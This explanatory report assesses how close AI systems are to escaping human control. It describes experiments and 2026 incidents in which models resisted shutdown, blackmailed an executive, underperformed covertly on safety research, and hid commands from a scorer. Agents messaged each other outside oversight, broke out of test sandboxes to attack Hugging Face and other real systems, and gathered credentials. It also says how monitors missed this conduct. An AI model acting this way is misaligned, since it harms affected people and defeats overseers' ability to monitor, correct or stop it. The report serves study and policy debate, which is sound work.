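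The best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had completed 41.3 percent, compared with about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but the leading agent still failed most projects.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of its publisher, the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

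These results are good evidence that current agents cannot replace people at most work, but weaker evidence that people can control those agents. GPT-6 Astra failed about four fifths of the freelance projects but broke into AISI's network in every completed run. A system could be bad at animation and many other paid jobs and still be good at the few skills an escape would require.

### Shutdown and workplace-conflict tests

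The best-known tests of behaviour date from 2025. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a warning that the computer would shut down before they finished. In early runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 attempts when it had not been told to allow it, compared with 7 when it had.

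Later experiments tested more models with many versions of the instructions. In some conditions, some models interfered with shutdown as much as 97 percent of the time, even though the instructions told them not to. They resisted more when the wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake. They were also less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions rather than a user's message, even though models should treat the developer's instructions as more authoritative.

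Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown did, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering.

This supports Thorstad's point that a clear request can change what an agent does. It is less reassuring about control, because in an emergency the operators may not have anticipated the conflict or worded their instructions perfectly. The obvious remedy is to put the off switch where the model cannot reach it. This works for a model in a sandbox but becomes harder as agents gain permission to manage computers.

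In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's, no model blackmailed anyone. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced Claude Opus 4's rate only to 37 percent.

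Those rates don't estimate how often an AI system would blackmail somebody in an actual office, because Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to leave few other options and put the compromising information in plain view. They knew of no such case in real use. They did show that the safety training of every major developer at the time could fail in the same way. All these models are now old, so the rates are also weak evidence of how the agents on sale at the end of 2026 would behave.

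### Underperformance and sabotage

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that staff using GPT-6 Astra for safety research had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without saying so. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes a follow-up test in which OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and varied only their stated purpose. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when told the work was capabilities research, and about 10 percent when told it was safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

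The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse these openly. The model instead appeared to be trying, which is a problem for control. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during reinforcement learning for reasons the company has not identified.

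A gap of this size is hard to see in daily use. A tester needs about 500 independent tasks of each kind to distinguish 10 percent from 16 percent with reasonable confidence. A researcher who gave the model a handful of tasks would see mostly failures under either label and could easily blame them on the difficulty of the work. This kind of failure could also distort other evidence, since developers increasingly rely on AI for the safety research that should reveal such problems.

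Google got a better result when it tested for a related danger. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading. A clean result limits how common sabotage can be in situations like those tested. If a model shows no sabotage in 300 independent trials, for example, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. That could still allow up to 10,000 cases a day in a service that handled a million such tasks daily.

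AISI found a different pattern in simulations it ran in September, in which GPT-6 Astra attacked the simulated software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such an attack tampers with code that other programs rely on. The newer model was better at hacking than its predecessors and, at least in this simulation, more prone to do it without authorisation. Reassuring results from one model evidently do not carry over to another developer's models or to the next version of the same model.

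### Are the behavioural tests sound?

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), a group of AISI researchers, criticised much of this work in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had grown close to their animals, collected striking anecdotes, and reported that the apes could form sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim, he found that Nim had mostly copied signs his teachers had just made.

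In their view, research on AI "scheming" risks the same mistakes. Researchers interpret a few vivid transcripts and describe models with words such as "pretend" or "want", often without a clear theory of what scheming would be or a comparison condition that could prove them wrong. Language models are trained on many stories about machines that resist being switched off, so a model given a similar scenario may simply continue the story.

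The criticism is strongest against isolated examples. Bengio and colleagues mention a game-playing AI that explained its silence by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. The claim could have misled another player, but a program that imitates how people talk in online games might produce it without any plan to deceive. They also describe an experiment in which a model disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of its actions, but only after researchers had told it to pursue its goal "at all costs".

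Intention arguably matters less for safety than for psychology. A model with access to real email can do the same damage by sending a blackmail message whether it has a survival drive or is playing a part. Bengio and colleagues use definitions that make no claims about inner experience. Intention still matters, though, for predicting where a model will misbehave. If the model is completing a familiar kind of story, developers can expect the behaviour to disappear in settings that look nothing like one, but if it is pursuing a goal, they should expect the behaviour wherever it serves that goal.

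Some researchers have started to run better experiments that can help separate these explanations. Lynch and colleagues varied the threat and the conflict of goals separately. Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the instructions and found that an apparent survival drive disappeared. OpenAI's study holds up best against the criticism because it compared matched tasks with a dull, everyday format and started from something staff had noticed in real work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues defend tests of shutdown resistance and replication as early evidence about component abilities, but say explicitly that the results don't show current systems can cause a full loss of control.

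Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which o3 considered whether its task was an alignment test and whether to do badly on purpose so that people would deploy it. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was a test. The model may behave better when it detects a test, in which case tests understate the danger. But this comparison relies on the model's own statements, and the runs in which it called the situation real may have differed in other ways.

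Training against bad behaviour can make models more likely to recognise when they are being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained o3 to follow written principles against covert action. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduces covert actions, so some of the improvement may not hold outside tests.

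Contrived tests therefore have two opposite biases. An artificial scenario may provoke behaviour that would never occur in practice, and a model that recognises the scenario as artificial may hide behaviour that would occur outside the test. More realistic tests reduce both biases. Developers can also replay tasks from actual use or examine records of what agents did outside experiments.

### The verdicts of 2026

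In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". One reason they gave was that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Another was that models had shown persistence, such as copying themselves, only in certain laboratory settings. When models did behave worryingly, they typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Bengio and colleagues also argued that an escape would require many abilities at once, over a long period and in the real world.

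In the Singapore Consensus, dated July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues repeated that conclusion. They wrote that evidence was growing for every ability they considered, but that current abilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". They cite the February document for this, and the two documents share a lead author, so this is hardly a second independent assessment. Neither group could consider GPT-6 Astra or anything released after it.

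Later results weaken some of the February reasons more than others. The claim that agents can't adapt or keep track over long tasks no longer holds for the best models, since GPT-6 Astra worked for a median of more than 40 hours to break into AISI's network and invented techniques to do it. It also had to combine several abilities, though for one narrow goal and with nobody resisting. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the covert underperformance, so it is no longer safe to assume that overseers will notice when a model misbehaves. Agents have also escaped test environments and broken into real companies' systems.

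The case for the original verdict now depends more on the difficulty of sustaining a long effort and overcoming active opposition. None of these tests required a model to get its own weights out of a developer's network, obtain computing power under a false identity, and stay running for months while skilled people tried to shut it down. The failures on freelance projects and open-ended research suggest that a model would fail at some point in such an effort. But the best score on freelance work rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in little more than a year, and Zero Energy was solved the first time AISI tested these models on it, so a verdict about what current systems cannot do may be out of date within months.

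## Incidents of AI systems acting outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI did not notice for more than a week. Unlike the blackmail and shutdown experiments, the test was not designed to provoke this behaviour, so some criticisms of those experiments do not apply. However, few AI users will encounter the conditions under which it happened.

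### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May. OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone, without internet access. Some got around both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another on an internal system. One team noticed signs of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or see how much it mattered. The July repairs happened to erase the messages, and hacking tests resumed.

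In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards on its public products. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than any customer's agents can. The agents behind most of the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, played a smaller part.

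| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents stuck on their tasks set up a new message board |
| 9 | An agent breaks into a customer's application at another cloud company, Modal |
| 10–12 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials online and go on to run code on dozens of its servers |
| 13–19 | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network and gain full administrator access to a research cluster |
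| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents, and they begin stopping the test |
| 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and makes its role public |

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later estimated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and copied some of it to a public page. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

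### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents, more than half, went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so only a small minority ever joined the board.

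The inquiry also changed the accepted explanation of the motive. In July, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the attack as an attempt to cheat by obtaining test material. But METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

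Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway. One stopped because it might do unauthorised harm, then resumed after another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. All these agents ran the same model in much the same situation, so a test of a few runs could easily have included only agents that refused.

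OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry. The investigators spent six days on its premises, four more than OpenAI first planned. The inquiry covered June 26 to July 13. It excluded earlier events in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise.

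The amount of material also limited the investigation. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one command as a different one. These were small trials aimed at the scorer, but they also altered the records the investigators were reading.

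### Anthropic's cases and others

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and it added a fourth in September. All four tests came from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

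Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning and so seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. To check this, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Some of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the case, because the model's reasoning led them to the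 same false conclusion.

AISI reported another case in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test. In this case, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was standard in its hacking tests at the time.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers behaviour that the company considers much less severe. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required payment or a token, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

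In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, though the page gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, a delay they called unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude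 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

The false tip took no skill, and Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a threshold based on dangerous capabilities would probably not have covered this incident. It shows how an ordinary gap in instructions can cause harm once an agent can act on the open web.

Incidents at other companies were also small. Researchers at Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its tasks required. Firewall alerts revealed the activity. At Meta, an agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without its user's approval. A colleague followed the advice, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. The agent caused harm only because a person trusted it, so this case is closer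 to passive loss of control than to an escape.

### Warning, bad security or too much persistence

Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain this one. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, co-author of a book on extinction risk from AI, who called the attack a warning shot and a reason not to make models smarter. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot". The argument for this view is that the agents, without direction, found unknown flaws, divided up work and kept an attack going for days. Hobbhahn and Soares spoke in July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew how many agents had worked together, and their case became stronger once that was known.

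Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal post. Compared with the cheating on tests that researchers knew of six months earlier, she wrote, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. This was her intuitive estimate of distance, not a probability or a date, and it rested on dimensions that have no agreed units, such as the number of agents cooperating, the ambition of their goals and their willingness to deceive. She thinks that within the next six months frontier agents will probably become able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without its knowledge. A takeover would still require later models to join the group, the company to hand over more and more of its work, and governments to come to depend on the same systems, and people could interrupt any of those steps.

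Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the incident an engineering failure. She told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure, and that this one was never sealed because it allowed a connection to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, where she used to audit systems, often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and that investors take stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful. That is a reason to be wary of OpenAI's account, but Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible.

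The evidence for the engineering view is good. When OpenAI later reran the hacking test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's cases to a misconfiguration rather than to a model deciding to break out. But the misconfiguration explains only how Claude reached real systems. Anthropic's reruns show that Mythos 5 kept attacking when it had strong reason to think the targets were real.

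A third explanation is that the agents were trying too hard to finish a task, rather than seeking freedom. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. In its October report, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. METR's findings also fit this explanation, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI's statement describes no attempt to copy the model's weights out of the company.

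This is probably the best explanation of the motive, but it is only partly reassuring, because Omohundro's chess robot doesn't want freedom either. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group, roughly as Omohundro predicted for systems with almost any goal. The prediction held only for some agents, on tasks that may have been impossible to solve honestly. The attack required both weak security and excessive persistence. A sealed environment would have contained the agents, and they would not have looked for a way out if they had given up on impossible tasks.

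### Did OpenAI lose control?

The UN panel found that all three of Bengio and colleagues' conditions for an escape (capability, tendency and opportunity) were present. Whether OpenAI lost control therefore depends on whether it had a clear way to regain it. The answer is different for its oversight of the system than for its power to stop it.

Oversight failed for more than a week. OpenAI was so unaware of its agents' activity that it contacted their victim as a worried customer. OpenAI still seems to have been able to stop the agents, since staff began shutting down the test on the day of the alert and later quarantined the main model's weights. This closely matches Wiener's example of an overseer who has a working off switch but learns too late to use it. The incident was plainly a temporary failure of control, but not a full loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition.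 No published figure suggests damage near $1.4 billion, where Stix and colleagues' "bounded" grade begins.

OpenAI may have been closer to losing control of the agents than the quick shutdown suggests. By July 19 the agents had full administrator access to a cluster that supported the virtual computers on which OpenAI ran such tests. They had sought this access, though no one has reported that they used it to resist being stopped. Many of their runs had ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, so the attack on Hugging Face wound down a week before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. The incident therefore doesn't show that OpenAI could have halted the agents when they were most active.

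### What incidents leave out

An incident shows that something can happen but gives very little evidence of how often, because the public rarely learns how many times it could have happened and didn't. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity, or one per 120 million. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). Neither figure estimates the risk in ordinary use. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to attack a real system, while AISI gave a hacking model internet access and removed its safeguards. Even under AISI's test conditions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent, because there were only 43 independent runs.

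The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case, which dated from January. A company that searches harder will seem to have worse models. Companies also choose much of what they disclose, and no law obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. If so, the sudden rise in reported cases in the summer of 2026 may partly reflect more openness, and comparing companies by their published incidents would penalise the more open ones.

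Tests can make misbehaviour look more or less likely than it is. Impossible tasks, missing safeguards and very large reasoning budgets make it more likely than in a customer's chatbot. But developers routinely use their strongest models in such settings, and several of these cases involved models that were not available to the public. Anthropic adds that its testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe because the company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

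Anthropic has also recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, which allows fairer comparisons. In one replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet.

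### Independent investigations and warning signs

METR considers its work at OpenAI an excellent precedent. Its broader agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Both inquiries still depend on the company inviting METR in. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits it knew while drafting and negotiating redactions that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. One critic of the OpenAI terms wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The critic also wants companies to be legally required to cooperate when an incident is severe enough, so investigators would not need an invitation in those cases.

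The 2026 cases also suggest what to watch for before a more serious failure. OpenAI's later review found that, over a training run that contributed to its internal model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and sent one another unauthorised messages. Both trends were measurable before the attack, although OpenAI used hindsight to tune the monitors that found them.

| Warning sign | Level seen in 2026 | A more serious level |
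|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking in training | Rose over one of OpenAI's training runs | Continues after the developer trains against it |
| Delay before detection | More than a week | Only outsiders ever notice |
| Cooperation between agents | About 1,200 on one message board | New models join a group that older ones set up |
| Concealment | Small trials aimed at an automatic scorer | Agents alter records to mislead human investigators |
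| Response to clear evidence of harm | Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous | The agent carries on regardless |
| Response to shutdown | No reported resistance at OpenAI | Agents use their access to keep running |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is sensible when agents can do a great deal in an hour, but staff will keep following the rule only if false alarms are rare enough.

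## Expert opinion on how close current systems are

The 2025 International AI Safety Report found broad agreement that the AI of the time was not capable enough for people to lose control of it permanently, as quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Experts disagree widely about future risk. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

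### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the most cited survey, conducted in October 2023. The survey was sent to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 percent. Respondents who were asked about extinction each saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

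| What respondents had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The first two rows are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from all such causes combined. Mentioning control probably reminded some respondents of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

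Wording affected the predicted dates even more. Respondents collectively gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is mostly a set of tasks. On the question about tasks, the 50 percent point was 17 years away for respondents asked to name a year and 34 years away for those given fixed years and asked for probabilities.

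Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the survey by Grace and colleagues may have leaned towards alarm. They tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely in the invitations and paying most participants $50, and they found no sign of a large response bias. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation disagreed, 6 to 8 percent of the researchers invited would still hold that view.

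Respondents were less sure that capable systems would have harmful tendencies. Of eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one with a median rating below "even chance". About 54 percent called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other AI problems.

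In early 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. This opinion concerns only one route to AGI, so it is weak evidence about whether other routes would work or whether people could control the result.

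### Newer surveys and what they measure

A University College London survey seems to contradict the 2023 results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most, and only 3 percent named existential risk (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The most common answers were malicious use, other misuse and misinformation, according to the full results in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Four percent named alignment and control, and 1 percent named disempowerment.

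The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys asking for probabilities hide the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion. Their own question has a different weakness, since we can't tell from a person's top worry how likely they think other outcomes are. The answers are also older than the publication date suggests. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the survey took place in the summer of 2024, before models that reason at length arrived. Of the respondents, 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9 percent saw more risks.

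Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities within five years at 21.5 percent if organisations took no new precautions. For misaligned AI, the figure was about 17 percent, or 9 percent with practical, cost-effective precautions.

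These numbers are high partly because "catastrophe" included any financial loss above $100 billion, as well as a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The category of dangerous capabilities also included misuse by people, so 21.5 percent is not an estimate of loss of control. Some experts had volunteered, and each rated only risks in their own specialities, which Saeri and colleagues think they may be especially worried about.

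Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered nearly the same question as the first in the table above. Their median answer before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. Changes in AI since 2023 and small differences in wording may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event on AI extinction are not typical.

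Officials are worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, and dozens of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans losing control of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026). IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had already reached the highest level they would accept to keep pursuing US leadership in AI. The survey closed before the incidents of summer 2026.

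Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer poll favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion has probably moved, but the questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain.

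### Those who think the danger is near

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, both changed their minds in 2023. Hinton had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass human intelligence. He left Google that May to speak freely, after concluding that digital systems might learn better than brains because many copies can share what each one learns. In August 2025 he still gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He has said that a baby's influence over its mother is almost the only example of a less intelligent creature controlling a more intelligent one.

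Bengio changed his mind after seeing from ChatGPT that progress was faster than he had expected. At a summit in India in early 2026, he was concerned about agents, because greater autonomy means less oversight, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. He does not claim that an ordinary chatbot is about to escape. He warned against waiting for a single "AGI moment" and recommended assessing models skill by skill, because they are strong at some skills and weak at others.

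Nate Soares is more pessimistic. He thinks developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them, so they can't choose the goals a superhuman system would end up with. After the Hugging Face attack, he told ABC News that it would probably take global cooperation to stop making models smarter.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, changed his position on slowing AI development in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to study for these dangers, and compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent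 botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In a June report quoted in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), Anthropic explained how self-improvement could cause a loss of control: the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. This could happen without any model planning an escape.

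### Those who think language models lack something essential

LeCun, who again dismissed fears of extinction in October 2026, argues that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world works or how to plan actions in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models fail unpredictably on problems unlike their training data, and that making them larger won't fix this. But an unreliable system can do harm without being capable enough to escape human control, and Marcus does not conclude that regulation can wait. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and told the US Senate that May that the country needed an agency for AI.

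The results of 2026 weaken some of these arguments more than others. GPT-6 Astra planned for more than 40 hours and invented new techniques to break into AISI's simulated network, so language models can carry out long plans, at least on a computer. Marcus's point about reliability has held up better. The best models still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, and most of Fable 5.2's freelance projects were not good enough. However, an AI system that could retry its attacks without being detected might not need to be reliable.

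### Those who think the question is the wrong one

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on AI's power rather than its intelligence, so they would ask what access institutions give it. The linguist Emily Bender has a more fundamental objection. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she and her co-authors described a language model as a system that strings together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. She sees predictions of doom and promises of salvation as two forms of the same hype, which in her view distracts from the people and companies responsible for present harms.

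In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) made a similar case in September, citing data centres and military AI. That argument is a good reason not to let forecasts of catastrophe crowd out other regulation, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. Hugging Face's servers were compromised whether or not the agents understood what they were doing.

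These positions overlap more than they appear to in public debate, because a person can doubt a particular piece of evidence about today's models and still be very worried about later ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped show that an apparent survival drive in two models disappeared when researchers clarified the instructions. He still puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

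### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, changed its expectations sharply in November 2026. It forecasts two milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers than replace AI with a team of the world's best humans. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every task.

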